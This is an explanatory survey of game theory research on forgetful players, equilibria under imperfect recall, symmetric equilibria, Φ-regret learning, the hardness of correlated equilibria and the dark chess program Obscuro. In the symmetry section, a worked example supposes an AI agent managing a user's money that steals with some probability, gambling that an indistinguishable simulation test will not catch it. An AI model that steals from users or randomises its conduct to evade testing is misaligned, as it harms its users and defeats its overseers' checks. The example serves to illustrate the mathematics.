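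Oesterheld and Conitzer co-authored this paper. Zhang's May 2026 publication list includes two papers with Oesterheld, this one and a 2025 paper on symmetric games, both led by Emanuel Tewolde. It includes eight with Conitzer: these two, two more on imperfect recall and regret matching, the two from 2023 on optimal equilibria and steering, and two on stronger forms of regret. Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, and Tewolde and Oesterheld are members. The three acknowledge funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures and Jaan Tallinn's fund at Founders Pledge.

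A game with a forgetful player may have no Nash equilibrium. In the forgetful penalty shoot-out, Ann picks left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She scores only if her two choices match and Bob, the goalkeeper, dives the other way. Ann's payoff is 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise, and Bob's is the opposite.

If Bob favours one side, Ann should always shoot to the other, and then Bob should switch to that side. If Bob dives each way half the time, Ann's only best replies are left both times or right both times, since any other strategy risks her two choices not matching. But Bob should then always dive to the side she picks, so no pair of strategies is stable. Ann can guarantee herself only a one-in-four chance of scoring, by tossing a separate coin for each choice, while Bob has no strategy that guarantees keeping her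 chance below a half.

The gap closes if Ann may toss one coin in advance and use it for both choices. She then scores half the time whatever Bob does, and an equilibrium exists. A team can do this by agreeing on a plan before the game, so there is always an equilibrium to find with the team belief DAG. But a forgetful agent would have to remember the result of the toss, so Tewolde and colleagues rule it out.

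### Evidential and causal equilibria

Since a Nash equilibrium may not exist, Tewolde and colleagues also study weaker conditions. They treat each information set as if a separate self controlled it, and ask whether that self could gain by acting differently while the others don't change. This is ambiguous when a player can pass through the same information set more than once (called absentmindedness), because a change of action at one visit may or may not also apply at the others.

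In evidential decision theory, choosing an action now is evidence of choosing it whenever the same situation arises, so a change of action applies to every visit to that situation. In causal decision theory, the change applies only to the present visit, because the present choice does not cause the others. A strategy is an evidential or a causal equilibrium if no change of the corresponding kind raises the player's expected payoff, as judged from the start of the game. Every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal equilibrium.

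The absentminded driver problem shows the difference. A driver on a road with three identical exits cannot remember how many he has passed. The third exit leads home and is worth 6, and every other outcome is worth 0. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, his expected payoff is 6c²(1−c), which reaches its maximum of 8/9 at c = 2/3.

This strategy is an evidential equilibrium, because changing c at every exit can only lower the payoff. It is also a causal equilibrium, because leaving the road and continuing give the driver the same total when the payoff at each exit is weighted by the chance of reaching it, which is 1, 2/3 and 4/9. Leaving has a nonzero payoff only at the third exit, so its total is 4/9 × 6 = 8/3. Continuing contributes 4/3 at the first exit, 4/3 at the second and nothing at the third, which also adds up to 8/3.

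Suppose c = 0, so the driver always takes the first exit and gets nothing. Continuing just once would not help, because the driver would then leave at the second exit, also for nothing. So c = 0 is a causal equilibrium. It is not an evidential one, since continuing with probability 1/2 at every exit would yield 3/4. A causal equilibrium is a point from which the payoff curve 6c²(1−c) does not slope upwards, and the curve is flat at c = 0 as well as at its peak.

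### How hard the equilibria are to find

For a single forgetful player, deciding whether some strategy reaches a given payoff is NP-complete if a small fixed error in the payoff is allowed. If no error is allowed, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

Finding an evidential equilibrium to high precision is PLS-complete when the number of actions at each information set is bounded. PLS contains search problems that always have a solution because a series of improvements must end, though perhaps after exponentially many steps. Finding a causal equilibrium is CLS-complete. CLS covers similar searches over continuous quantities, such as gradient descent, and consists of exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD. At moderate precision, both kinds of equilibrium can be found in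 polynomial time, again with a bounded number of actions in the evidential case.

In games with several players who may forget, deciding whether even an approximate Nash equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. This class contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some condition holds?", and most researchers believe it is larger than NP. Deciding whether an exact Nash equilibrium exists is ∃ℝ-hard and belongs to ∃∀ℝ, the class of such questions about real numbers. The same results hold for evidential equilibria. A causal equilibrium always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete, which is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in a game without forgetting.

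Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. But an equilibrium that is easy to find may give the agent very little, as with the driver who gets nothing at c = 0.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested how well algorithms find causal equilibria. Their 61 problems include agents tested in simulation, searches in which the agent must forget unsuitable candidates for privacy reasons, and randomly generated trees. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best strategy if it finishes, finished on only 28% of them. Gradient descent converged in 72% of the problems and regret matching plus in 90%. On a simulation problem with about four million positions, regret matching plus took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45 minutes.

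AMSGrad, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes, converged most often, on 98% of the problems. But the researchers gave it the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune. Regret matching plus matched the best payoff found by any method on 70% of the problems, against 61% for AMSGrad. None of these fast methods guarantees a good payoff, and the researchers constructed a case in which they all end up arbitrarily far below the best strategy.

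The success of regret matching was surprising because its known guarantees mostly concerned average strategies in zero-sum games, whereas the researchers used the last strategy it reached. A companion paper led by Ioannis Anagnostides, *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2026), supplied a theoretical basis. In a potential game, a single function measures what each player gains by changing its own strategy, as the common payoff does in a team. Tewolde and colleagues report that the companion paper proves that a version of regret matching plus converges to an approximate first-order optimum, the same kind of point as a causal equilibrium. Plain regret matching, which does not reset negative tallies to zero, can take exponentially long.

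### Players without shared labels

A forgetful agent has to behave the same way whenever it faces the same information set. Copies of one program are in a similar position, as are strangers who have no way to agree on who does what. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this connection precise in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*.

One example is an AI agent that manages a user's money. Investing the money is worth 1 to the agent and stealing it is worth 3, so without a test the agent would always steal. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation that it cannot distinguish from reality, and gives it no money if it steals there. If the agent steals with probability p, its expected payoff is (1−p)² + 3p(1−p), which is highest at p = 1/4.

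The same problem can be described as a game between two teammates, one simulated and one real, who must use the same p because neither knows which one it is. They average 9/8. If they could agree that one always steals and the other always invests, they would average 3/2, so having to act alike lowers their average by 3/8.

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of players and actions that sends all of one player's actions to the same player and leaves all payoffs unchanged. A set of strategies respects the symmetry if the relabelling leaves it unchanged too. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries.

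Suppose two strangers each name a colour. They get 12 each if both say yellow, both blue or both green, 10 each if both say red, and nothing if they differ. Yellow, blue and green are interchangeable, so without a shared convention neither player has a reason to single one out. If both choose among the three at random, they get 4 each on average, so red, which yields 10, is the best choice that respects the symmetries.

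The strangers can do better over many rounds, while still respecting the symmetries, if both follow the same rule. Each starts by picking one of the three good colours at random. After a mismatch, each tosses a coin to decide whether to repeat its own colour or copy the other's. Once they match, they stay with that colour, so their long-run average approaches 12.

Finding a game's symmetries is hard in general. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a game has any symmetry, other than leaving everything unchanged, is as hard as deciding the same for a graph. Finding a full description of a game's symmetries is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. When the paper appeared, researchers knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for either graph problem, though they doubted that the second was NP-hard. The task becomes easy if each player has a bounded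 number of actions, or if one looks only for symmetries that swap players and keep the action labels fixed.

Finding an equilibrium that respects given symmetries is PPAD-complete, so in the worst case the requirement adds no essential difficulty. In team games, the requirement does make the problem harder, because without it a program can read through the payoff table and pick the best entry. Requiring symmetry makes the problem CLS-complete, which suggests that no general method does much better than gradient descent.

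Having many symmetries makes the problem easier, because interchangeable actions must have equal probabilities, which leaves few unknowns. In rock-paper-scissors, all three actions are interchangeable, so each must have probability 1/3.

In two-player zero-sum games, a program can find an equilibrium that respects every symmetry without identifying any of the symmetries. It computes the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which takes polynomial time. Only one equilibrium has this sum, and relabelling it by a symmetry gives an equilibrium with the same sum, so the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

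## Learning against stronger deviations, and searching in dark chess

A no-regret learner does about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done, which can be a weak guarantee. Suppose Ann can also go fishing. On half of all days she hunts the stag and earns 2, but fishing would have earned her 3 and hunting hares would have earned nothing. On the other days she hunts hares and earns 3, and both alternatives would have earned nothing. Ann averages 2.5, while no fixed choice averages more than 1.5, so she has no regret. But she would have averaged 3 if she had fished on the days she hunted the stag.

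### From constant rules to swap regret

"Fish instead of hunting the stag" is a rule that turns the strategy a player was going to use into another one. Φ-regret is the average gain per round from the best rule φ in a set Φ:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\Phi=\frac1T\,\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_t}\big[\langle u_t,\phi(x)\rangle-\langle u_t,x\rangle\big].$$

Here x is a complete plan, π_t is the distribution from which the learner draws its plan in round t, and ⟨u_t, x⟩ is x's payoff in that round. If every player's Φ-regret is at most ε, their average joint play is an approximate Φ-equilibrium. If a mediator drew recommendations from it, no player would gain more than ε by applying a rule in Φ to its own recommendation.

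The larger Φ is, the stronger the equilibrium. If Φ contains only constant rules, which give the same strategy whatever the plan, Φ-regret is ordinary regret and the players approach coarse correlated equilibria.

One can write a plan for a game tree as a list of N zeros and ones, with one entry for each way the player's own part of the game can end. A linear rule makes each entry of the new plan a weighted sum of the old entries. These rules lead to linear correlated equilibria, all of which are also extensive-form correlated equilibria.

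A rule of degree k can multiply up to k entries together, so it can depend on combinations of choices. In poker, such a rule might be "fold the queen if the plan is to bet with both the king and the jack". When Φ contains every rule, Φ-regret is swap regret. The players then approach correlated equilibria in the strictest sense, in which the mediator tells each player their whole plan before the game starts.

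### Fixed points on average

The standard way to keep Φ-regret low, which Gordon, Greenwald and Marks published in 2008, uses a second learner that chooses rules. In each round this learner proposes a rule φ_t, and the player plays a fixed point of it, a strategy x_t with φ_t(x_t) = x_t. Once the payoffs are known, the second learner credits every rule φ with ⟨u_t, φ(x_t)⟩. Its regret for not having proposed φ is then

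$$\langle u_t,\phi(x_t)\rangle-\langle u_t,\phi_t(x_t)\rangle=\langle u_t,\phi(x_t)-x_t\rangle ,$$

which is exactly what the player would have gained by applying φ. So if the second learner has no ordinary regret, the player has no Φ-regret.

For a linear rule, finding the fixed point means solving a set of linear equations. For other rules it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*, avoid the problem by letting the player draw x from a distribution that only has to satisfy E[φ(x)] ≈ E[x]. They call this a fixed point in expectation. To find one, start from any strategy x₁, apply the rule repeatedly to get x₂ = φ(x₁), x₃ = φ(x₂) and so on, and pick one of the first L strategies at random. Nearly everything cancels in the average:

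$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)]-\mathbb{E}[x]=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(x_{\ell+1}-x_\ell)=\frac{x_{L+1}-x_1}{L}.$$

The error is therefore at most the diameter of the strategy set divided by L. (Zhang and colleagues measure distance by payoffs, which lie between −1 and 1, so their bound is 2/L.)

If a rule swaps two actions and the first strategy is to play the first action, (1, 0), the strategies alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). With L = 2, their average is (½, ½), which the swap leaves unchanged. With L = 3, their average is (⅔, ⅓), which the swap turns into (⅓, ⅔). The distance between those two points is √2/3, which is exactly the diameter of the strategy set, √2, divided by L.

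Because this rule is linear, the player could equally well play the average. With a nonlinear rule, the player has to draw from the distribution. For example, on the numbers from 0 to 1, the rule φ(x) = 1 − x² sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so tossing a coin between 0 and 1 gives a fixed point in expectation, but the average, ½, is not a fixed point, since φ(½) = ¾. Kuhn's theorem does not help for the same reason. Randomising separately at each information set can produce the same results as drawing a whole plan, but a nonlinear rule may treat the two differently. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to separate randomisation faces a PPAD-hard problem even with rules of degree 2.

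For rules of degree k, their algorithm brings Φ-regret below ε in N^(O(kd)³)/ε² rounds, where d is the depth of the game tree. For a related class, in which a deviating player may question k mediators before acting, it needs N^(O(k))/ε² rounds. In this class, k = 1 gives the linear rules and k = N gives every rule. Halving ε quadruples the number of rounds in both cases. Two groups had found methods in 2023 that handle every rule at once, but these need roughly N^(1/ε) rounds, so halving ε squares the number. Still, the algorithm for degree-k rules is hardly practical, since with k = 2 and d = 3 the exponent (kd)³ is already 216, before any constant factor. The averaging trick is more useful because, for games written as tables, it removes the need to solve linear equations in every round. This gave the fastest known algorithm for correlated equilibria at moderate precision.

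The next paper, *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025), by Zhang, Anagnostides, Conitzer and others, covers any set Φ whose rules are all linear combinations of a manageable number of features of the plan. The learning time is polynomial in that number and in 1/ε. Polynomials of degree k have N^(O(k)) features, so the exponent no longer depends on the depth of the tree. If the aim is only to compute an equilibrium, the time grows with the number of digits of precision. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) extends the idea of meeting a condition only on average to variational inequalities, a broad family of problems that includes equilibria and constrained optimisation.

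### The limits for correlated equilibria

Neither method efficiently minimizes full swap regret to high precision, and no learning method can. Zhang and co-authors first showed this in a short 2024 preprint, *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*. The proof is now part of a longer paper by Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. In some game trees, any learner needs a number of rounds exponential in the dimension of its strategy set to reduce its swap regret to one over a polynomial in that dimension. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the payoffs are fixed in advance.

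In games written as tables, low swap regret also protects a learner from manipulation. In the long run, an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm can earn no more than by openly committing to a strategy. In large game trees, a learner cannot get this protection from low swap regret within a reasonable time.

The version of the paper dated 17 November 2026 shows that finding a correlated equilibrium in polytope games is PPAD-complete, even for a central computer that can use any method. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. In a polytope game, each player picks a point from a region with flat faces, and the player's payoff is linear in their own choice. Game trees are a special case, but the hardness proof uses regions that do not come from trees.

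The theorem applies when the answer must be a list of joint recommendations with their probabilities, and the list's length is polynomial in the size of the game's description. With randomised reductions, it also covers longer lists that a computer can sample from quickly. The problem is PPAD-hard when the permitted error is exponentially small and, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, also when the error is only polynomially small. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but the paper states the second result conditionally until human experts have verified the proof. In two-player games where each player's payoff is a concave quadratic function of their own choice, the problem is hard with polynomially small error even without the conjecture.

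The proof uses fixed sets. A finite set S of points is a fixed set of a function f if every point in S is a weighted average of points in f(S). A single fixed point is a fixed set, and so is a cycle, such as {0, 1} under 1 − x². A two-player game connects fixed sets to equilibria. The first player wants its number x to match the second player's number y, and the second wants y to match f(x). In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x). In a correlated equilibrium, a player who hears a recommendation can only match the average of what the other might have heard, so the first player's recommendations form a fixed set.

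Replacing f with a function that moves only a small fraction α of the way from x to f(x) turns a cycle back into a fixed point. The points in a short cycle of the new function must lie close together. If f changes gradually, the moves from all of them are nearly equal, and since they add up to zero around the cycle, each must be close to zero. Every point of the cycle is therefore nearly a fixed point of f. With α = 0.1, for example, the replacement for 1 − x² sends 0 to 0.1 instead of 1, and repeated steps settle near the original function's fixed point, 0.618. General fixed sets need several values of α at once. The limit on the length of the list is essential, because applying f repeatedly already gives a fixed set with error ε and about 1/ε points.

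The original version, from May 2026, proved only the weaker result that in concave quadratic games the problem is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a function that draws points closer together. The same six researchers first published the PPAD result on 20 October in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), and the November version includes it.

That version still lists the problem for extensive-form games as open. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), who are outside the group, have since narrowed it in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to explore and derive their results. They show that the problem is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, for any number of players with perfect recall. For two players, they show that it is just as hard if the list of recommendations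 must stay within certain limits, which grow with the square of the game's size.

Their hardness proof attaches a guessing game to an ordinary two-player game. One player wants the two players' labels to match and the other wants them to differ, so each label must be completely unpredictable from the other player's recommendation. With m labels, that takes at least m² pairs of recommendations, which is nearly the whole list. The list is then too short to allow much correlation in the original game, so the recommendations there come close to a Nash equilibrium. It is unknown whether the task is still hard without a limit on the list.

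One kind of game with many moves, the Markov game, does have an efficient algorithm. In a Markov game, all players see the current state and act at the same time, and their actions influence the next state. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, solve these games for a fixed number of players and rounds. Simply working backwards from the last round can fail because players hear their whole plan in advance. Suppose a player can take 1.25 now or go on to a second round, where a coin toss decides whether it gets 2 or 1. Going on is worth 1.5 on average, but a player whose plan reveals that it will get 1 takes the 1.25. The researchers therefore choose an equilibrium for each state in which a player expects the same payoff whatever it hears. The method relies on everyone seeing the state, so it does not carry over to games with hidden information.

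### Searching without common knowledge

A program can also improve its strategy during a single game by subgame solving. Dark chess, which chess.com calls Fog of War chess, is a hard test of this. Each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can legally move to. Nobody announces check, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's king.

In ordinary chess, a program can analyse the current position in isolation. With hidden information, the best move also depends on what the player would have done in other positions, because the opponent may not be able to distinguish them from the current one. Poker programs deal with this by starting from a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game. They then look for a better strategy for the part of the game they have reached, while making sure the opponent can do no better there than against the blueprint.

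To do so, they list every position consistent with common knowledge. The list starts with the positions White considers possible, adds those Black would consider possible in any of them, then those White would consider possible in any of those, and so on until nothing new appears. In two-player Texas hold'em, the list has at most about 1.6 million entries. In dark chess, it can have more than 10^18. For example, if both sides lock their pawns together and shuffle their pieces behind them, each side has about two billion arrangements that the other cannot rule out, and the list contains every pair. The chains linking positions can also be long, even after only two moves each. Nine steps of "White might think that Black might think" connect the position after 1. Nc3 g5 2. Nh3 d5 to the one after 1. Nf3 e5 2. h3 Qh4.

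Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, shorten the chain. In the simplest version of their method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, the program keeps its blueprint strategy at every position it can rule out. This also fixes the opponent's best replies at positions further along the chain, so the program can discard those positions. It can account for the nearer ones by adjusting the payoffs, which leaves a problem roughly as large as its own information set.

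The shortcut can make play worse. Suppose Ann draws one of 100 numbered cards that Bob cannot see, each of them calls heads or tails, and Bob wins if the calls match. Ann's blueprint is to call heads 52% of the time whatever her card, which is close to the ideal 50%. When she draws card 17, she re-solves for that card alone and assumes she will still follow the blueprint with the other 99. Calling tails with card 17 then looks like an improvement, because it would lower her overall rate of heads to about 51.5%. But she reasons the same way with every card, so she always calls tails, and Bob can win every time by calling tails too.

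Zhang and Sandholm offer three remedies. The program can write each new solution into the blueprint and use it only from the next game on. It can instead choose at random, before the game, the information sets where it may re-solve, never including two that the opponent might confuse, so Ann could re-solve for only one card. If the blueprint is already an exact Nash equilibrium, the program can re-solve everywhere, and no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can exploit the resulting strategy, although other strategies might.

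Even without these remedies, re-solving made the strategy harder to exploit in all nine standard small games they tried, including versions of poker and liar's dice. It did harm only in an artificial game similar to Ann's. Their first dark chess program beat a simpler version of itself 59.5–40.5 but lost 9–1 to the world's top-rated player, often after gaining an advantage and then playing the endgame too pessimistically.

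### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe the successor, Obscuro, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. It works as follows on each turn.

1. It updates a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. The list averages about 17,000 positions.
2. It keeps the relevant part of the previous turn's search tree and, if needed, adds random positions from the list until it has 256 candidates for the current position. At the added positions, it assumes that the opponent sees everything.
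3. One processor thread improves both players' strategies with a variant of CFR, while two others extend the tree. To choose where to extend it, one player follows its current strategy and the other also tries neglected moves. The chess engine Stockfish 14 scores new positions as if both sides could see the whole board.
4. When time runs out, it stops extending the tree but goes on improving the strategies for a moment.
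5. It picks at random among at most three of the most probable moves, and only if its strategy guarantees at least the result it expected before the turn. Otherwise it plays the most probable move.

The 2021 program kept its old strategy at positions it had ruled out but its opponent had not. Obscuro recomputes its strategy at such positions, which allows longer bluffs. In one game, it captured a defended pawn with an undefended bishop. The opponent could not see Obscuro's queen, so recapturing would have risked the opponent's own queen.

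In its games against people, Obscuro ran on one desktop computer with a six-core processor. The results were as follows.

| Opponent | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| The top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The second row leaves out 17 games, for reasons such as lost connections or opponents losing on purpose. Zhang and Sandholm call Obscuro superhuman because of the last row. If the two sides were equally strong, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.2% of the time. The match is good evidence that Obscuro was the stronger player, but 20 games are too few to establish by how much, because the result is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The claim also rests on one opponent and on fast games, with three minutes a side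 plus two seconds a move, although people rarely play dark chess more slowly.

With a limit on the randomness of its final move, Obscuro scored 70.2% against a version without one. Recomputing the strategy at positions that only the opponent considered possible helped less, and Obscuro scored 58.0% against a version that kept the old strategy there. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation of positions with a crude count of material and visible squares, the weakened program lost heavily to the full one. It still scored 55.0% against the 2021 program over 10,000 games, so the improved search accounts for part of the gain by itself.

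Obscuro has to keep some randomness in its play, because an opponent who could predict its moves would in effect be playing ordinary chess. This randomness also means that Obscuro sometimes loses very quickly. After 1. c4 d5 2. Qa4, the white queen attacks the black king along a diagonal that Black cannot see, and Obscuro as Black occasionally replies with a pawn move that lets White capture the king. Such losses can be part of optimal play, since guarding against every hidden threat would worsen its overall results more.

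Obscuro has no guarantee against a player who studies its weaknesses. It has no blueprint for the whole game, only the strategy from its previous turn, so the guarantees from 2021 do not apply. Within the trees it searches, a perfect opponent could typically gain about half a pawn, but that figure excludes the positions the method discards.
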